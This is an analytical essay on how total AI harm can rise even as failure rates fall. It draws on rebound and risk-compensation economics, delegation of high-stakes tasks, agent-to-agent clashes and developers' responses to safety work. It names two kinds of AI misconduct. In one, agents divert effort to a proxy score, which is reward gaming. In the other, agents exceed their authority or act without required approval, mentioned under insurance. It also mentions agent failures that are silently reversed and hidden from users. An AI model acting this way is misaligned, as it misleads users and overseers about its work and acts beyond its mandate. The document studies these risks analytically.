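# Total AI risk as systems become more reliable and more widely used

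## Failure rates and total harm

The failure rate of an AI system is the chance that one task or action goes harmfully wrong. Total harm depends on this rate, on how many tasks the system performs and on how much damage each failure does. People often overlook the last two and treat a falling failure rate as falling risk. Suppose a company lets an AI system pay 1,000 supplier invoices a month, and one payment in a hundred goes to the wrong account. The company has 10 wrong payments a month. A better version then gets only one payment in a thousand wrong, and the company, reassured, gives it 20,000 invoices a month. Wrong payments double to 20 a month, because use has grown twentyfold while the failure rate has fallen only tenfold.

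In symbols, the volume N is the number of tasks or actions in a period, p is the failure rate, and the stakes s are the average harm when a task fails. Total expected harm is their product:

H = N × p × s

If a wrong payment costs $500 on average to correct, H rises from 1,000 × 0.01 × $500 = $5,000 a month to 20,000 × 0.001 × $500 = $10,000. The break-even growth, meaning the growth in volume or stakes that exactly cancels a fall in the failure rate, is tenfold here, but the company's volume grew twentyfold. The new system would meet a limit of one failure per 500 payments, which the old system would exceed. An absolute target limits the total number of accidents. If it were 15 wrong payments a month, the old system would meet it with 10, and the new system would exceed it with 20.

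H is an average, so it is the same whether failures happen one at a time or all together. Correlated failures occur together because systems share a fault or react to one another. If every copy of a system has the same fault, for example, the company may see no wrong payments for years and then thousands in a day.

Much of the current concern is with agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. For agents, it matters whether N counts tasks or single actions. An agent that takes 50 actions per task, with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each, will make at least one error in about 5 per cent of its tasks. Developers measure and price AI use in tokens, units of text roughly as long as a short word, but token use only loosely tracks the number of tasks or actions. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI changes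 the boundaries of companies, argues that cheaper tokens also raise demand for longer reasoning. Token use can therefore rise while the number of tasks stays the same.

### More use

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently can increase total consumption. Many people in Britain feared a coal shortage at the time, and a common reassurance was that better engines and furnaces would make the supply last longer. Jevons calculated the coal used in any branch of industry as the number of works times the average tons each consumes. If a blast furnace needs less coal to make the same amount of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of pig-iron falls, demand for it grows, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the more efficient ones save. In Scotland the coal needed per ton of iron fell by more than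 two-thirds while total consumption rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

Jevons's product has the same form as volume times failure rate, and one of the book's examples applies to AI almost unchanged. Thomas Savery's early steam engine let steam act directly on the water, without a piston, and lost so much heat that the running cost kept it out of use. Jevons remarked that it burned no coal because it burned coal too fast. Similarly, an AI system that nobody trusts with payments makes no wrong payments until it becomes good enough to use.

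Economists define the rebound effect as the share of an expected saving that is lost to extra use. If cars become 5 per cent more efficient and fuel use falls by only 2 per cent, the rebound is 60 per cent. When the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, total use of the resource rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox. Whether this happens depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use for each one per cent fall in price. People found thousands of new uses for iron as it became cheaper, but they did not eat proportionally more when food became cheaper, and the gains in farm productivity mostly moved farm workers into other jobs.

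The coal story therefore describes only a possible outcome. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies Jevons's reasoning to the use of AI for checking and grading work, warns against treating the analogy as a law, since rebound depends on demand, substitution and the other costs of the activity. One of its examples is a firm that used to check a sample of 10 per cent of its transactions and can now afford to check them all. The volume of checking rises tenfold but can rise no further unless the firm checks some transactions more than once.

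A furnace owner pays for every ton of coal, so a saving in coal always lowers the owner's costs, but an AI user pays for only some of the AI's failures. The full price of a task to the user includes the failure costs that the user bears. If wrong payments come out of the company's own account, a more reliable system has a lower full price even at the same price per token, so the company has reason to use it more. If the losses fall on suppliers or customers, better reliability does little to lower the full price and so does little to increase use in this way. Cheaper tokens still increase use, and the losses from the extra failures then fall on people who didn't decide on the extra use.

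### Riskier use

Protection can also change how people go about an existing activity. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the American car safety rules of the 1960s and found evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". Drivers want to arrive both quickly and safely, and a seat belt makes speed less dangerous, so they may use part of the added safety to drive faster. Researchers call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman described the result as more accidents but milder ones, and called his original study "primitive". Since the 1975 study, the dispute has been about the size of the effect.

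In the formula, Jevons's mechanism raises N, because there were more furnaces, though ironmasters were no more careless with coal than before. Peltzman's effect can occur even if people drive no extra miles, because it lies in how they drive. It begins with a device that lowers s, the harm in a crash. Drivers then respond in a way that raises p, the chance of a crash, and their faster driving also pushes s back up a little.

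*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes an AI version of Peltzman's argument. Some agent software can undo the earlier steps of a task when a later step goes wrong. If undoing is easy, developers may be tempted to relax the test of whether an action matches what the user meant, because fewer interruptions make the product smoother. The agent then guesses more and fails more, and the software undoes the failures without the user noticing. The developer gets that benefit, while others pay for the computing and bear the wider risk of constant reversals. The paper proposes counting every reversal against the agent's record, much as aviation safety programmes log near misses. It argues from incentives and does not measure how often developers give in to them, but it does identify reversals as something to count, since a user who sees only the final result would miss them.

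### Higher stakes

Use can also spread to tasks where a failure does more harm. *The Headless Firm* describes agents moving from "drafting", where a person still reads the text before anything happens, to "executing", where the agent makes the trade or signs the contract. This shift can happen even if the volume of use stays the same and users are as careful as before.

The table compares the invoice case with two variants. In the riskier-use row, the company buys a tool that reverses most wrong payments, which cuts the average harm from $500 to $100, and then stops checking the agent's work closely. In the higher-stakes row, the company keeps the volume at 1,000 but uses the better system for contracts instead of invoices.

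| | Tasks a month (N) | Failure rate (p) | Harm per failure (s) | Failures | Expected harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $500 | 10 | $5,000 |
| More use | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 20 | $10,000 |
| Riskier use | 1,000 | 4 in 100 | $100 | 40 | $4,000 |
| Higher stakes | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

The row with the most failures has the least harm. In the higher-stakes row, failures drop from ten to one but harm doubles, so someone who counted only incidents would report a large improvement. The riskier-use row also shows a partial offset, since the company gave up most of the benefit of its new tool but still ended up $1,000 better off.

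### The argument for AI, and the reply

Managers usually keep a task away from an AI system because the system costs too much, it makes too many mistakes, or the firm would have to pay for the mistakes. Falling prices weaken the first reason and better reliability weakens the second. Insurance has begun to weaken the third. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy for American businesses that covers, among other things, an agent that exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. In the strongest form of the argument, each manager sees a cheaper, better and safer option and takes it, and each decision may be sound by itself. But better reliability lowers only the failure rate, p, while it encourages growth in both volume, N, and stakes, s, which multiply each other. After a tenfold fall in the failure rate, total harm rises if volume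 and stakes each grow a little more than threefold.

Parts of this argument can work in the other direction. Rune Kvist, a founder of the AI insurer AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards together build confidence in adopting AI, but that insurance also gives firms a financial reason to reduce risk. *The Headless Firm* likewise treats liability as a brake. The risk from an agent's errors grows in line with volume, so a vendor liable for those errors must price them in, however cheap computing becomes. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* allows for a partial rebound in which routine AI evaluations become abundant while high-stakes ones stay scarce, so N would rise sharply and s would fall.

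The main reply to the argument is that, historically, most safety gains have been only partly offset. Later studies of road safety mostly found that changes in drivers' behaviour offset less than half of the direct benefit, and estimates of rebound in household energy use also tend to fall well short of 100 per cent. This is good evidence against assuming that people will always offset a safety gain completely, but weaker evidence about how much use will grow. Seat belts were introduced in a country where most households already had a car, and a safer car doesn't give people more time to drive. A firm, however, can give agents twenty times as many tasks within a month. The Scottish iron trade, a young industry still finding new uses for its product, may be the closer comparison for now, though a single favourable example from 1865 should not carry much weight either.

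The second part of the reply is that AI may replace something worse. In the opening example, the company moved 19,000 extra invoices to the AI system. Suppose clerks had previously paid those invoices and made errors on three in a thousand. The clerks then made 57 wrong payments a month and the old system made 10, for a total of 67. After the switch there are 20, so the company's failures have fallen by more than two thirds even though the AI system's failures have doubled. If the 19,000 tasks are instead new use, meaning tasks that nobody would have done without the AI, there were no clerks' errors to avoid and the total has risen from 10 to 20. Much of the disagreement is about how much AI use replaces people's work and how much is new. Even new use that adds harm may be worth having, since people presumably gain something from the new tasks, but H does not measure that gain.

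### Reliability and safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Reliability is the narrower property of doing what the system's specification requires. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers routinely confuse the two. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another.) They write that "Reliability is not safety", and argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe whatever its score.

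Kroll and colleagues give the example of a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used the cost of each patient's past care to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, the model systematically underestimated their needs. Forecasting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. Kroll and colleagues also point to surveillance, where a system can do more harm as it gets better at recognising objects. N × p × s covers only harm from failures, so it excludes this second kind of harm, in which no task has failed from the operator's point of view. Total harm from AI use can therefore be larger than the formula gives.

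Kroll and colleagues' standard, that any system that causes harm is unsafe, is hard to apply when deciding whether to adopt a system. It would make every hospital and road unsafe, and it doesn't help someone choose between an AI system and a tired clerk. Kroll and colleagues would answer that safety engineering aims to eliminate losses, whereas risk management accepts a tolerable number of them. Risk management is the right approach for comparing total harm. But their criticism of how engineers arrive at a low probability of failure, p, still applies to it, because p can change when the same system is used in a different setting.

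A system's good record in one job may not carry over to another, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful record on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. A company that lets an agent sign contracts because it has paid invoices well makes the same kind of inference. Signing contracts carries higher stakes, and the agent's failure rate was measured on invoices.

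## The arithmetic of growing use and falling failure rates

For small changes in the factors of H = N × p × s, the percentage changes simply add up:

growth in H ≈ growth in N + growth in s − fall in p

Total harm rises when volume and stakes together grow faster than the failure rate falls. If volume grows by 1.5 per cent a month, stakes grow by 1 per cent and the failure rate falls by 2 per cent, total harm rises by about 0.5 per cent a month.

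Large changes have to be multiplied instead. If p falls by a fraction f, total harm stays the same when the product of volume and stakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). A doubling cancels a 50 per cent fall, a tenfold rise cancels a 90 per cent fall, and a hundredfold rise cancels a 99 per cent fall. Doubling times are often easier to work with. If the failure rate halves every 12 months and volume doubles every 8 months, then after two years the failure rate is a quarter of what it was, volume is eight times as large, and total harm has doubled, assuming stakes are unchanged.

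The p in this formula is the rate of harmful failures, which can rise while a model's error rate falls. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) splits p into the chance that the system fails and the chance that a failure then leads to harm, which depends on how much of the work is automated. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 2 per cent of tasks and reviewers miss a tenth of them. If every missed mistake causes harm, p is 0.2 per cent. If a new model makes mistakes on 1 per cent of tasks, but the company cuts back its reviewing so that half of them get through, p rises to 0.5 per cent.

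The growth condition is only arithmetic and does not show whether the safety gain caused use to grow. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014) make this point about energy in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*. Demand for energy grows for many reasons, and only the growth caused by an efficiency gain counts as rebound. If AI use would have grown just as fast anyway, a lower failure rate has reduced harm compared with what would have happened without it, even if total harm is still rising. Determining when a safety gain itself raises total harm requires a model of how users respond to it.

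### Users who respond to the full price

Oi (1973), in *The Economics of Product Safety*, argued that demand for a risky product depends on its full price. For an AI task, let L be the harm when the task fails, which stays fixed for now, and let c be everything else that the user pays, including fees and staff time. If the user bears the whole loss, the full price is c + pL. With a constant price elasticity of demand ε, use is

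N = A(c + pL)^(−ε)

where A sets the size of the market. The expected failure cost pL makes up a share θ = pL/(c + pL) of the full price. A 1 per cent fall in p therefore lowers the full price by only θ per cent, and use rises by about ε × θ per cent. Total harm is N × p × L, so the 1 per cent fall in p pulls it down while the extra use pushes it up. It rises only if

ε × θ > 1

If each use costs $1 (c) and carries an expected loss from failure of $1 (pL), failures make up half of the full price. Total harm then rises as the failure rate falls only if ε, the elasticity of use with respect to the full price, exceeds 2. If ε is 3, a 10 per cent fall in the failure rate lowers the full price from $2.00 to $1.90, use rises by about 17 per cent, and total harm rises by 5 per cent. If ε is 1.5, use rises by only 8 per cent and total harm falls by 3 per cent.

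As p falls further, θ shrinks and the effect weakens. In the table, c stays at $1 and ε at 3, and the market is just large enough that users give the system 1,000 tasks when the failure cost is $1.

| Failure cost per task (pL) | Full price | Failure share (θ) | Tasks (N) | Total harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $5.00 | 80% | 64 | $256 |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 50% | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | 33% | 2,370 | $1,185 |
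| $0.25 | $1.25 | 20% | 4,096 | $1,024 |
| $0.10 | $1.10 | 9% | 6,011 | $601 |
| $0.01 | $1.01 | 1% | 7,765 | $78 |

As reliability improves, total harm rises and then falls. It peaks when θ equals 1/ε, where the failure cost is c/(ε − 1), or 50 cents here. When the failure cost is $4, the system is so unreliable that hardly anyone uses it. At 10 cents, nearly all of the full price is c, which better reliability doesn't reduce. Even a perfect system would cost $1 a task, so use can never exceed 8,000 tasks, while p can keep falling towards zero. In this model, better reliability raises total harm only at an early stage, and only if ε is greater than 1.

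The same reasoning explains why better fuel economy rarely raises total fuel use. *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) shows that greater efficiency raises total energy use only if the elasticity of demand for the service with respect to its energy cost is above 1, and that energy is often a small part of the full cost. It cites figures for American car travel in which the driver's time costs more than three times as much as running the car and more than six times as much as the fuel. Fuel is then less than an eighth of time and running costs together, so total fuel use would rise only if the elasticity of demand with respect to that combined cost exceeded 8.

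Many AI tasks have a similar cost structure. A lawyer may spend an hour checking a contract that an AI system drafted for a few dollars, so most of c is the lawyer's time. Slightly fewer errors will hardly change how many contracts the lawyer drafts this way. The lawyer would draft many more if errors became rare enough to stop checking, because c would then fall sharply.

The formula simplifies in two other ways. It keeps the elasticity constant, although demand for most things eventually runs out. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound from better heating to decline rapidly once a home is warmer than 22°C. The formula also covers only one kind of task. *The Microeconomic Theory of the Rebound Effect and Its Welfare Implications* (Chan and Gillingham, 2015) shows that common elasticity shortcuts can give biased estimates, depending on whether people use other goods alongside the improved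 one or instead of it. For example, a safer coding agent could increase the use of AI tools for testing and deployment, and the calculation would omit those tools' failures.

### Cheaper tasks and costly safety

If only c falls, total harm rises at any positive elasticity, because use grows while p stays the same. If c halves to 50 cents while pL remains $1, the full price falls from $2.00 to $1.50. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, use and total harm both rise by about 15 per cent. In general, a 1 per cent fall in c raises total harm by about ε × (1 − θ) per cent.

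With AI, c and p often fall together. If c falls by g per cent while p falls by f per cent, both small, total harm rises when

ε × [(1 − θ) × g + θ × f] > f

If θ is one half and c and p fall at the same rate, the elasticity ε needs to exceed only 1, instead of 2. If c falls three times as fast as p, an ε above 0.5 is enough. Much of the dispute about total harm therefore depends more on how fast prices fall and on measured elasticities than on reliability.

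Some safety improvements cost money, which pushes the full price back up. A developer can lower p by letting a model reason for longer or by having a second model check the first, but both raise c. If 50 cents of computing removes 50 cents of expected failure cost, the full price stays at $2.00, use doesn't change, and total harm halves. Gillingham and colleagues draw this distinction for energy, between a "zero-cost breakthrough" and an improvement that a policy requires, which may raise the product's price.

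Geistfeld's economic survey *Products Liability* (1997) adds a reason to expect little extra use from required safety. If buyers know the risks, sellers add safety until the last dollar spent on it saves one dollar of expected injury. Near that point, a little more safety barely changes the full price, which is the purchase price plus the expected cost of injury. A rule that requires slightly more safety than the market provides should therefore hardly increase use. An invention that makes safety cheaper does increase use, because it lowers the full price.

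However, buyers often don't know the risks. Geistfeld gives the example of a product whose risk of injury doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which buyers could take a very long time to notice from their own experience. Demand depends on the failure cost that users expect, which can fall faster than the real one. Suppose the real failure cost falls from $1.00 to 90 cents, but after a run of good results users believe it has fallen to 50 cents. With c at $1 and an elasticity of only 1, use rises by a third and total harm by 20 per cent. Total harm would have fallen if users had known the real failure cost.

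Users may also bear only a share b of the loss, in which case the failure share of the full price becomes θ = bpL/(c + bpL). If half of a $1 loss falls on the user, θ is one third, and ε must exceed 3 for a fall in p to raise total harm. If users bear none of the loss, a fall in p lowers total harm at any elasticity. But total harm was probably higher to begin with, because users ignored the losses when deciding how much to use the system.

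### Users who delegate higher-stakes tasks

The calculations so far treat the harm per failure as fixed, so a different model is needed for the spread of AI use to higher-stakes tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current techniques can reduce failure rates but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require, so further gains in reliability could open up many more of these tasks to AI.

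In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), users who know a system's expected error on each task delegate the task if that error is below a threshold. This illustration makes the threshold depend on the stakes. The number of tasks with stakes s is proportional to s^(−α−1), so higher-stakes tasks are rarer. The value of a task to the user is s^γ, where α and γ are both between 0 and 1, so value rises with the stakes but less than proportionally. Users delegate a task when its value exceeds the expected loss p × s, where p is the probability of failure.

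The condition s^γ > p × s holds for all stakes below a limit S = p^(−1/(1−γ)). With γ = 0.5, a tenfold fall in p raises this limit a hundredfold. Adding up the expected harm p × s over every task below the limit gives roughly p × S^(1−α), and substituting for S gives

H ∝ p^((α−γ)/(1−γ))

A lower p reduces the harm from tasks that users had already delegated, but it also leads them to delegate new tasks with larger stakes. If α is greater than γ, the reduction is larger than the added harm, and total harm falls. If α is less than γ, the exponent is negative and total harm rises as p falls. A small α means that high-stakes tasks are fairly common, and a large γ means that they are valuable enough for users to want to delegate them.

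The table applies this to a million possible tasks with stakes of $1 and upwards. In every row γ is 0.5.

| How tasks thin out | Failure rate (p) | Highest stakes delegated | Tasks delegated | Failures | Total harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (α = 0.25) | 1 in 100 | $10,000 | 900,000 | 9,000 | $3.3 million |
| Slowly (α = 0.25) | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | 968,000 | 968 | $10.5 million |
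| Quickly (α = 0.75) | 1 in 100 | $10,000 | 999,000 | 9,990 | $270,000 |
| Quickly (α = 0.75) | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | almost all | 1,000 | $92,000 |

Failures fall by about 90 per cent whether tasks become rarer slowly or quickly as the stakes rise, but total harm triples in the slow case and falls by two thirds in the quick one. In the slow case, the 68,000 newly delegated tasks account for about $10.2 million of the $10.5 million in total harm. A regulator or insurer would need records of the tasks' stakes to notice this difference.

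The power laws are assumptions chosen to simplify the algebra, and the real values of α and γ are unknown. The pattern ends once users have delegated even their highest-stakes tasks. Raising the limit then adds no new tasks, so total harm falls in proportion to p.

Organisations may also be more careful than the rule assumes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* argues that in high-stakes work they require strong evidence that delegation is safe, because one bad failure can outweigh many small gains. Suppose users act as if the failure rate were ten times their best estimate. With γ at 0.5, the limit on stakes falls a hundredfold, and in the slow-thinning case total harm is roughly 30 times lower. But total harm still rises as p falls, because a fixed safety margin lowers it by a constant factor without changing the exponent. To prevent the rise, users would have to become more cautious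 as systems became more reliable, which seems unlikely.

### Harm from interactions

Some failures need two systems, such as two agents that overwrite each other's changes to the same file. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500. If each pair has a chance q of a harmful clash in a given period, and a clash does harm s on average, then

H = N(N − 1)/2 × q × s

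When the number of agents, N, is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the harm, so the failure rate per pair, q, must fall to about a quarter of its previous value to keep harm constant. For small changes, q must fall by about twice the percentage by which N grows.

This makes small trials misleading. Each agent can clash with 9 others in a trial of 10 agents and with 999 others in a deployment of 1,000, so its failure rate from clashes is 111 times higher in the deployment, even though no agent has become worse.

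*Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models* (Sunil, Þórðarson and colleagues, 2018) applies the same formula to aircraft that choose their own routes. It counts conflicts, which are predictions that two aircraft will soon come closer than the rules allow. The basic model assumes equal speeds and an even spread of headings, altitudes and positions. In simulations of more realistic traffic, some of these assumptions made the model substantially underestimate conflicts, and correcting for the actual traffic pattern restored its accuracy. Clashes between AI agents would similarly depend on how many of them work on the same files or accounts, since agents that share nothing cannot clash.

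On roads, some harm grows in proportion to driving and some grows faster. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2005) note in *The Accident Externality from Driving* that more than 70 per cent of American car accidents involved several vehicles. If this 70 per cent of accident costs grows with the square of driving and the other 30 per cent grows in proportion to it, 1 per cent more driving adds about 1.7 per cent to accident costs. Doubling driving would multiply costs by 3.4 (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4), so accident rates would have to fall by about 70 per cent to cancel the increase.

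The effect of an extra driver on other drivers' insurance costs varies with how crowded the roads are. Using insurance data from 1987 to 1995, Edlin and Karaca-Mandic estimated that a typical extra driver in California raised other drivers' total insurance costs in the state by $1,725 to $3,239 a year. In North Dakota the figure was about $10, too small to distinguish from zero. Similarly, the harm that AI agents cause one another could be too small to notice while there are few of them.

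Crowding can eventually reduce harm too. Vickrey (1970), in *Externalities in Public Facility Use*, reasoned that encounters between cars rise with the square of traffic density, but that very heavy traffic moves so slowly that collisions do little damage. On California freeways in the early 1960s, an additional mile of driving added about 50 per cent more accidents than the average mile. Yet across states, death rates per mile were lowest where traffic was dense. Software agents do not slow down as their numbers grow unless someone builds in a limit.

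Designers can also reduce the number of pairs. *The Headless Firm* compares services that connect directly to one another with services that each connect once to a shared protocol. The number of direct links can grow with the square of the number of services, so 100 services could have up to 4,950 links, compared with 100 through a shared protocol. The paper is about coordination costs, and its authors founded a company that builds such infrastructure. The paper's argument applies to clashes only if the shared protocol keeps agents from interfering with one another, and a fault in the protocol could affect all of them.

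Incentives can also make the failure rate rise with volume, an effect that a forecast would miss if it multiplied today's failure rate by future volume. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that can divert effort from useful work to a proxy score. As total diversion rises, businesses expect to keep a smaller share of their profits, which makes useful work less rewarding to the agents and leads to more diversion. This feedback is limited because useful AI services become more valuable as they become scarcer, and because further diversion brings the agents less reward. If the feedback is still strong enough for diversion to grow faster than AI capacity, adding capacity reduces useful output.

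### Total harm and total welfare

Total harm and total benefit can rise together. In the slow-thinning case above, the fall in the failure rate raised expected harm from $3.3 million to $10.5 million. In the same model, the delegated tasks are worth $9.0 million before the fall and $30.6 million after. If the users bear all the losses, their net benefit rises from $5.7 million to $20.1 million, even though their expected losses more than triple.

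This is the usual view of rebound among economists. Gillingham and colleagues argue that people who drive more in an efficient car do so because they prefer to, so the extra driving is a net loss only if the harm to others outweighs the drivers' own gains. They even call policies meant to suppress rebound probably counterproductive. The argument assumes that people know what they are choosing. It is weaker for AI users who underestimate the failure rate, because some of their new tasks would not be worth doing once the true risk of failure is counted.

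It is weaker still when the losses fall on third parties. Suppose the price of an AI task falls from $1.00 to 50 cents and use rises from 1,000 to 2,000 tasks, with the new tasks worth 75 cents each to their users on average. Users then gain an average of 25 cents on each new task. If each task also causes an expected loss of 20 cents to someone else, each new task still produces a net gain of 5 cents. If that loss is 40 cents, each new task makes society 15 cents worse off, but the price cut is still beneficial overall because users also save 50 cents on each of the original 1,000 tasks. The price cut does more harm than good only if the loss to others exceeds 75 cents a task.

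A safety improvement can leave its users worse off. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, model people whose safety depends partly on one another's care. A free improvement in safety always helps if no one's care affects anyone else, but when it does, the improvement can lead everyone to take less care, and the combined effect can outweigh the direct benefit. Whether people take more or less care depends on the technology. Better brakes may make attention more worthwhile, because an alert driver can do more with them, while tired drivers may skip a rest if the road has rumble strips at its edge.

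In a hypothetical AI version, many firms have agents that exchange files, and a corrupted file costs the firm that receives it $16,000. Each unit of care a firm takes lowers its own chance of a loss by 10 percentage points, and if every other firm takes one unit, that chance falls by another 40. If no firm takes any care, a loss is certain. Taking x units of care costs a firm $500 × x². Each firm minimizes its own expected cost by taking 1.6 units, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of a loss. Its expected loss is $3,200 and its care costs $1,280, for a total of $4,480. A free recovery tool then cuts the damage from a corrupted file to $12,000. Each unit of care now saves a firm less, so every firm cuts back to 1.2 units and the chance of a loss doubles to 40 per cent. The expected loss rises to $4,800 and care costs $720, so each firm's expected total is $5,520, about $1,000 more than without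 the tool.

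## How developers respond to better safety methods

A better safety method can change how capable a system developers build and how widely they release it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model more reliable by training it on people's judgements of its answers. The economist Philip Trammell suggests that the method may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have.

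### One developer

In Trammell's model, a single developer deploys a system that either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. S is the amount of safety work that other people have already done. The developer then chooses C, which combines the system's capability and the breadth of its deployment. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe, or survival probability, is e^(−C/S), so it falls as C rises and increases with S. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value that the developer places on a world without the system. The developer picks C to maximise

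e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Each small increase in C raises the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the survival probability at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer stops where the two rates are equal, which gives C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the risk is never worth taking and C is zero. Otherwise the survival probability is

e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(k/S − 1)

When k is zero, the survival probability is 1/e, or about 37 per cent, whatever S is. If safety work doubles, the developer doubles C, which exactly cancels the gain. When k is positive and S doubles, the developer doubles C + k. Since k is fixed, C more than doubles, and the survival probability falls. More safety work raises the survival probability only if k is negative, meaning that the developer considers a world without the system worse than the catastrophe.

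The table sets k at 1. The last two columns also cap C at 3, beyond which the developer would gain nothing even if safety were no concern.

| Safety work (S) | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

When S doubles from 2 to 4, the developer triples C from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61 to 47 per cent. If C had stayed at 1, survival would have risen to 78 per cent. The developer still gains by its own standards, which value the world without the system at 1, because its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9. People who value that world at more than about 6 would be worse off.

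With the limit, survival falls and then recovers, as the last column shows. This is a valley of the kind Guest and colleagues (2023) describe when they discuss risk compensation in AI as "the dangerous valley problem". Trammell's example is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototype, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, because reckless flying would save passengers little more than a few minutes and some of the ticket price.

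In Trammell's model, the developer sees the safety work before choosing C. If the safety work came after that choice, survival would improve. Real development mixes the two, so a new safety method can reduce risk for a while before developers respond to it. This delay makes compensation hard to measure, since a researcher who sees no change in developers' behavior in the month after publishing a method may be looking too early.

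### What the result depends on

The result comes from a property that the exponential formula shares with others: extra safety work lets the developer multiply C by some factor and keep the same survival probability. Safety work therefore makes added capability less risky, which encourages the developer to choose more of it. With the formula 1 − C²/S, survival stays at two thirds when k is zero. When k is 1, raising S from 5 to 16 leads the developer to raise C from 1 to 2, and survival falls from 80 to 75 per cent. The formula S/(C + S) has the same property but gives a more extreme result. Once S exceeds k, the developer's expected payoff keeps rising with C, so without a limit on C the survival probability heads towards zero.

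Some safety work does not lead developers to choose more capable systems. Suppose every version of a system carries an extra 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from one fault, however capable the system is. Fixing the fault raises the expected payoff by the same proportion at every level of capability, so a developer that was going to build the system anyway has no reason to change its plans. Trammell therefore recommends work that improves the safety of the medium-capability system a company already plans to deploy, but not of a more capable one it is holding back.

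Developers can also misjudge the risk. If a developer believes that S is twice its true value, it chooses C = 2S − k, and when k is zero, survival drops from 37 to 14 per cent. Such a constant error does not change whether safety work raises or lowers the risk. Developers compensate more if they overestimate how much each new method adds, and less if they underestimate it.

### Competing developers

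Competition gives developers another reason to turn safety gains into performance. In the model behind Trager, Bova and colleagues' *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), the highest performance each firm can reach depends on how safe its system is. A safety breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, but it also lets firms build more powerful systems to outcompete their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

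Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, notes that total risk can end up higher than before the breakthrough only if the safety method works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for deciding who wins the competition. The group considers both conditions restrictive and the outcome highly unlikely in practice. Trammell's model has a general property similar to the first condition. When that property holds, a positive k and plenty of room to raise C are enough for safety work to backfire. Trammell still expects compensation to be partial in most real cases, partly because C is often close to its limit.

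The tradeoff model has a similar limit, a performance boundary beyond which further gains are too expensive. Firms at the boundary cannot trade safety for more performance, so any safety improvement reduces risk. Firms far below it may trade away every small improvement, and total safety starts to rise only once safety is cheap enough for them to reach the boundary. Safety research may therefore help most when firms care little about safety, since such firms are probably already at the boundary. If the research also helps firms push the boundary outwards, they again trade some of the added safety for performance.

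*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. It finds that cheaper computing can likewise raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance grows faster with computing. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals can often do harm. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of that work, explains that the rivals may take more risk to catch up.

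All these models assume that developers respond to the level of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development during a simulated race. Whether they chose unsafe development depended on the state of the competition, not on the level of risk or their own attitudes to it. If companies behaved the same way, a better safety method would not make them more reckless and most of its benefit would remain, but companies that fell behind would still choose unsafe development.

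### Regulating only one of two developers

Trammell distinguishes risk compensation, in which outside safety work leads a developer to raise C, from crowding out, in which it leads the developer to do less safety work itself. A safety rule can cause crowding out when two companies build a product in sequence. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The creator invests in safety first, the specialist can add more, and they share the revenue from the product.

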